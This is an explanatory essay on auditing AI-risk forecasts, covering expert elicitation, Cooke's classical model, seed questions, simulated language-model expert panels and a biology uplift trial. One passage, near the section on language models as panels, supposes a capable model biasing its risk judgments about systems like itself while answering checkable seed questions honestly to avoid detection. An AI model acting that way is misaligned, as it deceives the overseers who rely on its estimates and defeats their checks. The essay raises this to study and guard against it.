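The formula is equivalent to the chance of success plus the chance of failure, minus 100. Swapping the two chances doesn't change the result, so the score cannot distinguish an optimistic model from a pessimistic one. A model that gave every hopeless venture a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would score zero. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, scores −15, which would count as pessimism.

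They published the average answers of six models from a smaller run. The last column, added here, is the average for success minus the average for failure.

| Model | Success | Failure | Score | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
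| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Gemini Pro 3.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 count as optimists even though both rated failure as more likely than success, and by a wider margin than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the supposed pessimist. Haiku's positive score comes entirely from its high estimates for failure. The last column does not measure bias either, because nobody knows how often the people in the scenarios would have succeeded. Cho and Koshiyama treat 50% as neutral when they write that Sonnet underestimates opportunities, but the scenarios give no reason to think 50% is the correct average.

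A total above 100 may come from a habit of giving a high figure to whatever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama varied whether a scenario concerned a stranger, "you" or a friend, and the scores hardly moved. That is evidence against flattery, but the habit could also keep the scores steady. A better test would use pairs of outcomes where neither is good or bad, such as whether a committee will choose the blue logo or the green one. If a model's totals still came to 113, optimism could not be the reason.

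In a pilot with seven models, Cho and Koshiyama applied the same formula to other kinds of rating. GPT-5.4 scored +21.1 when rating the significance of a scenario's opportunities and risks, and −37.4 when rating how strongly it would recommend acting and not acting. They take the change of sign as evidence that the bias depends on the task. But an opportunity and a risk can both be significant, so those two ratings need not add up to 100.

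GPT-5.4-mini's answers to a typical pair cannot both be right, so the probability scores prove error, but they do not show that the error is optimism. A model that passes one check may still fail another. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Yet when Cho and Koshiyama strengthened the evidence for an outcome step by step, the model's estimate moved the wrong way in a third of the comparisons.

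### Causes missing from the list

Risk analysts often split a danger into its possible causes, which psychologists call unpacking. A fault tree is a diagram that does this for a technical failure. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three had published in 1978, which tested whether people notice when a fault tree is incomplete. They showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and asked how many of every 100 failures belonged to each. Other students saw the same tree with three of the named branches removed. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch's share should have grown by the total the first group had assigned to the three removed branches. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about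 15 years of experience.

| Who judged | Branches removed | "Other" in full tree | "Other" should become | "Other" became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "other", while students who saw the same shortened tree moved 16%. A later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject did better but still adjusted too little. People may adjust too little because they forget the causes left off the list, because the categories are ambiguous, or because they find the list credible. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested these three explanations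 against each other.

In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start. This is why itemised lists of risks tend to understate the total risk. Suppose an analyst correctly puts the listed routes to an AI disaster at 1% in total. If she thinks unlisted routes make up 14% of the whole risk, she will estimate the whole at 1%/0.86, or about 1.2%. If they actually make up 47%, the correct figure is 1%/0.53, or about 1.9%.

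That argument needs an assumption, though. Slovic and colleagues compared people with one another and not with breakdown records, so the experiment shows only that the groups disagreed. We readily side with the people who saw the full tree because we already know that car batteries go flat. For AI, the analyst has to assume that the routes missing from her list are real and account for a substantial share of the risk. Engineering history gives some support for this assumption. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems, which were supposed to be independent, because their cables ran close together.

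Unpacking can also make estimates too high. If people slightly overestimate every named item, the total for a list of forty items will be far too high. A short list in a safety case is therefore some reason for a reviewer to suspect optimism, but the reviewer would need to know how the developer estimated each item before suspecting optimism in a long list.

### Two questions about nearly the same event

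Grace and colleagues' survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023, contains an even larger inconsistency. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when this would be true of every *occupation*. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the occupation milestone should come no later than the task milestone, or at least soon after. But the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and not until 2116 for occupations.

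The gap already existed in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put the even-odds date 122 years away for occupations and about 45 years away for tasks. In the 2022 survey, the gap was 104 years. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons and similar jobs, which may have made people think of obstacles. Some respondents may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although the question asked only whether it would be feasible.

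Forecasts also depend on whether the question asks for a date or a probability. Respondents who named the year in which task automation would reach a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed future years implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues weighted both versions equally because they could not tell which was more accurate. AI Impacts' later analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, also combined the answers about tasks and occupations, and found that the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling the answers into one forecast does not resolve the inconsistency between them.

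AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and its *FAQ* listed the results as "coming soon". In 2026, Sarma and colleagues still used the question on full automation to illustrate how much wording affects expert surveys.

The wording effect can be far larger for small risks. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw example odds for other unlikely events gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those who didn't. The examples may have taught people how to express a small number or persuaded them that a small number was expected.

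### Scoring people by one another's answers

Since nobody can score forecasts of a catastrophe against the outcome, some researchers score them against other people's answers. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist, proposed a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer it. An answer earns more the more common it is compared with what people predicted:

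score = ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

Suppose 100 experts say whether the chance of an AI catastrophe exceeds 1%. Thirty say yes, but all 100 had predicted that 20 would. Each yes earns ln(30/20) = +0.41 and each no earns ln(70/80) = −0.13. The score also rewards accurate predictions of the shares. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes "yes" will therefore usually expect yes to be more common than the group predicts, and so expect a higher score for answering yes. Prelec proved that under certain assumptions, including a large group in which everyone else is honest, answering honestly gives the highest expected score.

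The method rewards only honesty. Suppose the experts rely on a flawed evaluation, and a sound one would have led 90 of them to say yes. They still give 30 yeses and predict 20, so every score stays the same. The method could give Evans, who believes the risk is 2% but publishes 0.5%, a reason to be candid if he values the reward more than the model's release. It would not correct the estimate of Adams, who sincerely believes the risk is 0.5%.

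Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, is simpler. Two groups forecast the same thing, and each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) summarises an experiment in which Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, scoring against the truth, or simple reporting with no score. Reciprocal scoring made people significantly more accurate than simple reporting, and scoring against the truth was not significantly better than reciprocal scoring. People spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources under one kind of scoring as under the other. The experiment was closer to scoring people against a chosen stand-in for the truth than to full reciprocal scoring, but it suggests that people work harder when they expect to be scored.

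Extra effort helps if the truth is easier to find than a shared mistake. But if both groups estimate a 1% risk at 0.1%, they both get the top score, and a forecaster who knows better scores lower by saying so. The scoring then rewards the shared bias, which was already impossible to detect from the groups' answers.

Forecasts of opinion are also easy to mistake for forecasts of events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of an expert panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Its report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The same average could have come from members who were all certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, and who therefore gave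 it no chance of being the majority view.

### One death rate asked in four ways

An inconsistency proves that somebody is wrong, but determining the direction of the error requires outside information. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which that information was available. Four groups each used a different format to judge how deadly various illnesses were, and the researchers converted all the answers to deaths per 100,000 people affected.

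| Illness | Deaths per 100,000 patients | Deaths among a given number of patients | Survivors for each death | Survivors, given the number of deaths | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 1 |
| Tuberculosis | 852 | 1,783 | 188 | 8,520 | 1,535 |
| Cancer | 10,889 | 10,475 | 160 | 21,749 | 37,500 |

The four answers for each illness contradict one another. All four are too high for influenza and too low for cancer, while for tuberculosis some are too high and others too low. Averaging the formats, as Grace and colleagues did with their two versions, would have helped with tuberculosis but could not have produced the true rate for influenza or cancer. Answers can also agree and still be wrong. If all four groups had put influenza at 400 deaths per 100,000, they would have passed the consistency check while overstating the death rate by a factor of 400.

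## Auditing expert panels with questions whose answers are known

Slovic and colleagues had the mortality figures, so they could tell which death rates people had overestimated. An investigator can check AI risk experts in a similar way by asking them seed questions, whose answers the investigator already knows or will soon know. The experts' answers show how far they err, and in which direction, on matters close to the AI risk judgments that nobody can check.

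Seed questions are an optional part of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning experts' knowledge into numbers. The organisers define each quantity precisely, give every expert the same evidence and combine the answers by a fixed rule. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts first answer alone, then read an anonymous summary of one another's figures and reasons and revise their answers. A three-round study usually takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). This exchange can clear up misunderstandings, but it probably won't remove a bias that all the experts share.

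### Cooke's classical model

In 1991, the mathematician Roger Cooke published the classical model, a method for scoring experts on seed questions. For each question, an expert gives a low value, a median and a high value, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Asked what percentage of a company's staff will click the link in next month's fake phishing email, she might say 10%, 20% and 40%. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, and a result of 26% would fall into the third. If she is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values will fall into the four bins over many questions.

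The statistical accuracy score measures how well the actual counts fit those percentages. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the calculation:

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

Here *N* is the number of seeds, *s* is the share of true values that fell into a bin, *p* is the share that should have, and Σ sums over the four bins. *T* is zero for a perfect fit and grows as the fit gets worse. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

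Suppose four experts answer the same ten seeds, all about quantities where a higher value means more danger.

| Expert | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Accuracy score | True values above the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | 5 |
| Farah | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 | 5 |
| Grant | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.011 | 9 |
| Hughes | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.011 | 1 |
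| Ito | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 5 |

Grant's *T* is 20 × (0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05)) = 11.2. His empty bin adds nothing to the sum. A calibrated expert would do at least this badly about 1.1% of the time, although this chi-squared figure is only approximate with so few seed questions.

An expert could earn a good accuracy score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score that rewards narrow ones. The analyst takes a range that holds the truth and every expert's values, then extends it by 10% at each end. The score for one seed is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the fraction of the extended range that each bin covers, and the analyst averages it over all the seeds. On a range from 0 to 100%, an expert who answers 10%, 20% and 40% scores 0.88, while one who answers 5%, 20% and 60% scores 0.44.

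Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their accuracy and information scores. With information scores of 0.44 for Farah and 0.88 for Grant, the products are 0.30 and 0.009, so Farah would get 97% of the weight in a panel of two. Accuracy dominates because it can differ a hundredfold between experts, whereas a twofold difference in information is already very noticeable, according to *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which describes the World Health Organization's use of the model for foodborne disease. The analyst also chooses the accuracy cut-off that gives the combined panel its best score on the seeds, and experts below it get no weight.

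### A test for direction

Grant underestimates danger and Hughes overestimates it, yet they get the same score. Cooke's accuracy score doesn't show the direction of an expert's bias, because reversing the order of the four counts leaves *T* unchanged. Weighting changes each expert's influence on the panel's estimate but not the expert's own figures, so a panel whose members all underestimated danger as Grant does would still produce an estimate that is too low.

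A sign test shows the direction of an expert's bias. If an expert is unbiased, each true value is as likely to lie above her median as below it. The chance that at least nine of ten true values fall on the same side is then 22 in 1,024, or about 2%. Grant's result is therefore good evidence of optimism, and Hughes's is good evidence of pessimism. Ito has five true values on each side, so the test shows no bias. His very low accuracy score comes from ranges that are too narrow.

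Before the analyst counts the results, all the seed questions must be scored so that a higher value means more risk. If a question asks what share of attacks a filter will block, the analyst has to reverse the scale, because a high true value means less risk.

Ten seed questions are enough to detect only a strong bias. Suppose an expert is moderately optimistic, so that 70% of true values lie above her median. A sign test at the usual 5% level would detect this bias about 15% of the time with ten questions and 59% of the time with thirty.

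The test also assumes that the seeds are independent. If all ten concern one new AI model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable, that single surprise can push nearly every true value above the expert's median. If errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, an unbiased expert would have nine or more true values on the same side of their medians 36% of the time, compared with 2% for independent seeds. Calleo found the same weakness in Cooke's accuracy score. In simulations with dependent seeds, a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Recruiting more experts does not solve this, because they are all scored against the same true values.

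### Do good scores carry over to other questions?

Weighting helps only if experts who do well on the seeds also do well on the questions that matter. There is some evidence that the scores reflect real knowledge. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution beat their students on both scores when the questions were technical. Cooke and his colleague Goossens compared ways of combining experts in 45 cases, and performance weights beat equal weights in 44. But they judged the results using the same formula and seeds that had set the performance weights.

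Cross-validation is a fairer test. The analyst sets the weights using some of the seeds and then scores the weighted panel on the others. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies. Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 32 of them when the same seeds were reused, and in 26 when some were held back. On the held-back seeds, the performance-weighted panels were less statistically accurate than the equally weighted ones but scored better overall because their ranges were narrower. That is a bad trade-off for anyone worried about missing a disaster. The test also shows only that skill carries over from some seeds to others, since the true answers to the target questions rarely become available.

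Critics also object, as Calleo summarises, that the weights depend heavily on the choice of seeds and that the accuracy score, unlike the Brier score, does not always reward honest answers. The classical model's defenders reply in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"* that the product of the model's two scores does reward honesty in the long run. Robert Clemen, one of the critics, thinks the model probably needs more than ten seeds to work well, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), but each extra seed takes up the experts' time.

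The case for testing experts is stronger than the case for weighting them. Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. The accuracy score does not record the direction of errors, so this figure does not show whether the experts leaned towards optimism or pessimism.

### Seeds for a catastrophe

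According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal seed is a quantity that becomes known only after the experts answer, so they cannot recall it from memory. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* adds that seeds should be closely related to the target questions. No seed is closely related to an AI catastrophe as a whole, but an analyst can divide the path to catastrophe into steps and look for seeds for each step.

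| Step in an AI-assisted attack | Possible seed | What the seed leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the ability | Its score on a test not yet run | Whether the ability holds up outside tests |
| The model helps a novice | The result of a laboratory trial still under way | Help to skilled groups over many months |
| The safeguards fail | Hours that hired testers need to get past a new filter | Attackers with more time or stronger motives |
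| Somebody tries | Attempts that AI companies report next year | Attempts that nobody notices |
| Many people die | Size of the next natural outbreak | The response to a deliberate release |

The seed questions get less relevant further down the table. Researchers have made the most progress on the second row, by asking experts to forecast the results of biology trials. A good record on those forecasts is weak evidence of good judgment on the last two rows, where an expert needs to understand terrorists and public health systems more than AI.

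Testing each step is still worthwhile because small errors multiply. If five steps must all succeed and an expert gives each a 20% chance when the true chance is 30%, she will estimate the chance of overall success at 0.03% instead of 0.24%, nearly an eightfold error. Ten seed questions could easily fail to reveal the bias at any one step.

Seed questions are also much better at testing an expert's medians than her extremes. She may judge the typical cyberattack correctly and still be far too confident that none will do a thousand times the usual damage. Only one true value in twenty should exceed her 95th percentile, so checking that percentile takes dozens of seed questions. For her 99.9th percentile, she would have to answer about a thousand questions to produce one expected true value above it.

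The choice of seeds can also introduce bias. A company that picked only questions on which AI had done worse than expected would make its experts look pessimistic. When a company polls its own staff, as Anthropic has done about its models' abilities, someone outside the company should therefore choose the seeds.

### Planted errors in a risk model

Reviewers can also be tested by planting false estimates in the material they review. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test by SaferAI, a research organisation. It used a model of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a small company's files and demand payment. The team falsified three of the model's twelve probabilities, rewrote the reasoning to match and sent everything to a cybersecurity expert. They warned him that some values might be false, but did not say which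 or how many.

| Step | Original estimate | Planted estimate | Expert's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | A little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files to use for extortion | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

He objected to all three changes, each time in the right direction. If he had missed them, the model's estimated probability of a successful attack would have fallen by about 40%, because the model multiplies the steps together and the third change outweighs the other two.

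Catching three planted errors out of three is weak evidence about reviewers in general, because a reviewer who spots only 37% of them would catch three in a row about 5% of the time. The warning probably made this reviewer more alert than usual, and the changes were large. Murray and colleagues report only his comments on the planted values. A reviewer who called every estimate doubtful would catch every planted error, so a full test also needs his reactions to the nine genuine estimates.

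A larger version could measure the direction of a reviewer's bias. The investigator would plant equal numbers of errors that make the attack look too easy and errors that make it look too hard. A reviewer who caught most of the first kind but few of the second would be accepting estimates that understate the risk. But even a perfect score would show only that the reviewer agrees with the team's original estimates, and the team marked the evidence for all three as weak.

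### Checks on the experts in a cyber risk study

SaferAI then used the method to estimate uplift, the amount by which access to an AI system raises a person's success at a task. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each made about 50 estimates for a ransomware scenario, such as the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. For each estimate, the expert imagined an AI system that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The experts then discussed their estimates in a session led by superforecasters and revised their answers.

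The researchers had no true values for these quantities, so they checked the experts in other ways. They reasoned that experts should give wider ranges when their estimates are far from everyone else's, so for each expert they calculated the correlation between range width and distance from the other estimates. It ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts widened their ranges when they disagreed with the others and some hardly did. The researchers also noticed that one estimate was a third of the level without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored that baseline. Another expert gave identical answers for easy and hard test problems.

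These checks can expose carelessness, but an expert who was confident, right and alone in their view would do badly on the first one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues acknowledge that the whole group might be far from the truth. A companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), recommends structured elicitation with calibration, but the cyber study gave all nine experts equal weight.

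Some errors come from the model's assumptions, and scoring the experts would not correct them. Their likely direction is easier to see, however. The model omits routes to a successful attack that nobody listed and barely accounts for rare, enormous losses, which biases its estimates downward. Estimates that rest on tests will also be biased downward if the tests fail to reveal everything an AI system can do. But the model assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and omits new defences, which biases its estimates upward.

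### Language models as panels

Few experts know both AI and another dangerous field. Jackson and colleagues heard this repeatedly at a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. The participants saw superforecasters as a partial substitute, but doubted that these generalists could judge how much an AI ability helps with a particular step of a cyberattack. Many also wanted to know whether language models could stand in for experts.

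Murray, Quarks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of how much AI increases total harm was more than ten times Claude's. The researchers warn that the simulated panel may systematically underestimate risk, although the human panel's estimates could also be too high.

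Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions whose answers they knew. They hid one AI system's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark (a standard set of test problems), showed five simulated experts how other systems had done, and asked them to estimate the hidden rate. The table gives the results for two models from 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

| Benchmark | Correlation with the true rates | Average error, in percentage points | Average error from guessing the mean |
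|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95 to 0.97 | 5.7 to 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 to 0.98 | 4.5 to 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 to 0.93 | 4.9 to 5.6 | 16.7 |

These are good estimates, but neither measure shows whether they tend to be too high or too low. The correlation would be just as high if every estimate were ten points too low, and the average error counts overestimates and underestimates the same way. Lorenz and Fritz also grouped similar predictions and compared each group's average with the actual rate. The gaps averaged between 1.6 and 4.1 points, so any overall bias is no larger than that. But a bias of four points would still be 40 times as large as a risk of 0.1%. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

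This accuracy may not carry over to unknown risks. The panels mostly filled gaps among results they could see. On CyberGym, they were least accurate for the strongest systems, which had outperformed everything the panel was shown, and a dangerous new model would be such a case. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, the simulated panels estimated a rise of about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, while human experts had estimated 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

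Simulated experts also share mistakes. In a ransomware question, the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The question concerned the average payment, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started by multiplying the two figures. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the models' reasoning, and clearer wording fixed it. Personas can reach agreement through discussion without any new information, which can hide such errors. Discussion reduced the typical difference between personas on the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5, while the difference between models barely changed, from 4.8 to 4.4.

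Seed questions can help filter out poor models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models and found the weights most useful when some members were unreliable. When all the members were strong, simple averaging did about as well.

Using AI to judge the risks of AI is also circular, as Jackson and colleagues point out. A more capable model might recognise that its answers will affect decisions about systems like itself, and bias them. Seed questions would not expose this if the model could tell them apart from the real questions, because it could answer the seed questions honestly and bias only the rest.

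Jackson and colleagues suggest, for both human and simulated panels, comparing a risk model's estimates with the results of uplift trials before feeding those results into the model. Murray and colleagues hope to publish their predictions before such trials begin, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

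## Expert forecasts tested against measurements and trials

Researchers can test experts' forecasts on one measurable step towards an epidemic, since they can't stage an epidemic to check whether experts judged its risk correctly. For example, they can use a seed question that asks experts to predict whether an AI model will help a beginner grow a virus, then measure the result.

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected expert predictions about two steps towards an AI-assisted epidemic: when AI models would match leading specialists in practical virology, and how much a model would help beginners in a laboratory. The experts underestimated the risk on the first question and overestimated it on the second.

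### An ability that arrived years early

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. The respondents then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios about what AI could do. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if, by early 2026, a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

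The median respondent did not expect a model to match the top human team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, to compare models with human teams. The institute's paper, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that OpenAI's o3 had already reached the top team's level by April 2025. Models had probably also reached a second of the thirteen abilities, answering long questions about biological threats.

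The experts thought this ability would raise the risk, so predicting it too late was optimistic. Their median estimates also show how much the date mattered. Suppose one expert held both median views, putting the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if a model passes the test by early 2026. Her 0.3% must then be an average of 1.5% and a lower estimate for the case in which no model passes by then, weighted by the probability she gives each case. Even if the lower estimate were zero, she could not have given a pass by that date more than a 20% chance. If she gave it 10%, her estimate without a pass would be about 0.17%. On learning that a model had passed, she should have raised her overall estimate fivefold, to 1.5%.

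Experts questioned later gave lower estimates. After o3 passed the test, the institute asked a different panel about nearly the same event in 2028, and the median estimate was again 0.3%. These experts may not have heard about o3, or they may have thought the test meant less than the first panel had assumed. A laboratory trial gave them a reason to doubt the test's significance.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

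Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for four hours a day, with goals but no instructions.

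The main measure was how many people completed all three tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without it (6.6%).

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters to predict both rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues give the medians in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column, added here, is the second rate divided by the first.

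| Forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups | |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

All the groups expected too many successes. Superforecasters came closest to both rates, and virologists, who know the work best, were furthest away. However, the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. The ranking also depends on the measure. The virologists' main mistake was to think that almost a third of beginners could do the work with the internet alone. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by only 1.3, which is closer to the actual ratio than the superforecasters' factor of two. In percentage points, the superforecasters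 expected a slightly smaller gain than the virologists did.

The trial's designers made the same mistake as the forecasters when they chose the number of participants, assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Hong and colleagues point out that forecasters of social science experiments also tend to overestimate treatment effects, so the panel's error may come from this general habit rather than from a particular fear of AI.

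### What nine successes can rule out

The trial is stronger evidence against some forecasts than others, although critics object that so few people succeeded that the result means little. If 27% of beginners with AI could do the work, four or fewer of the 77 in the trial would succeed only about one time in a million. If the superforecasters' 16% were right, that would happen about 0.4% of the time. The panel's 12% for the internet group is less clearly wrong, because at that rate five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time. So the panel overestimated how many beginners would succeed with AI, but it may have been nearly right about those without it.

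The trial is much weaker evidence about uplift. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The panel's medians imply a ratio of about 2.3, which the trial does not rule out because it lies inside that interval. The trial does rule out the panel's expected gain of 15 percentage points, since a rough 95% interval for the true gain runs from −10 to +7. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

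Active Site tried to get more out of the trial's data by looking at parts of the work. Its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, lists the success rates for all five tasks, including a warm-up and an extension that did not count towards the main measure.

| Task | Internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping cells alive | 55% | 69% |
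| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and succeeded at keeping cells alive about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped the beginners, but less than most forecasters had expected.

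The participants misjudged the models in a similar way. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people who had AI became less convinced that it helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### How the risk estimates moved

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and one another's predictions, then re-estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

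The most accurate forecasters had therefore started with a slightly lower estimate of the risk than the rest. But the difference is tiny compared with the disagreement within the panel, where the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Knowing who had predicted the trial best would have helped little in choosing between those two figures. Parry and colleagues ranked people on twelve questions with known answers. If these came largely from the one trial, a single surprising result could decide the answers to most of them.

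Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, which bears on the transfer assumption. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would raise their estimate of the risk of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of people could complete the tasks, the estimate would be 1.3%. In the first case, a fivefold uplift in the laboratory a little more than doubles the estimated risk, so about half of the change in laboratory success carries over on a logarithmic scale.

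That is an opinion about transfer, not a measurement, but it can be compared with how the forecasters revised their estimates. They had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and learned that 5% had, also a fivefold difference. By their own view of how such results affect risk, this should have cut the median risk estimate by more than half, to about 0.13%. It fell by a third, and almost half of the panel changed nothing. They may have had good reasons, since a forecaster who thinks that any attack in 2028 would come from trained scientists would learn little from how beginners perform. It could also mean that people revise a risk estimate more readily for a hypothetical result than for a real one.

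The forecasters' estimates were also much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues see this as a sign that the results helped to build consensus. But the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, which alone could have brought their estimates together.

### Opposite errors can cancel out

Biosecurity experts expected models to take longer than they did to match virologists on a test, and they overestimated how much models would help beginners in the lab. Both errors could come from assuming that a model good enough to beat virologists on the test would also be good enough to guide an amateur. Experts who assumed this would have expected both abilities to arrive together, some years away. Models passed the test early, but passing was a weaker sign of practical help than the experts had thought.

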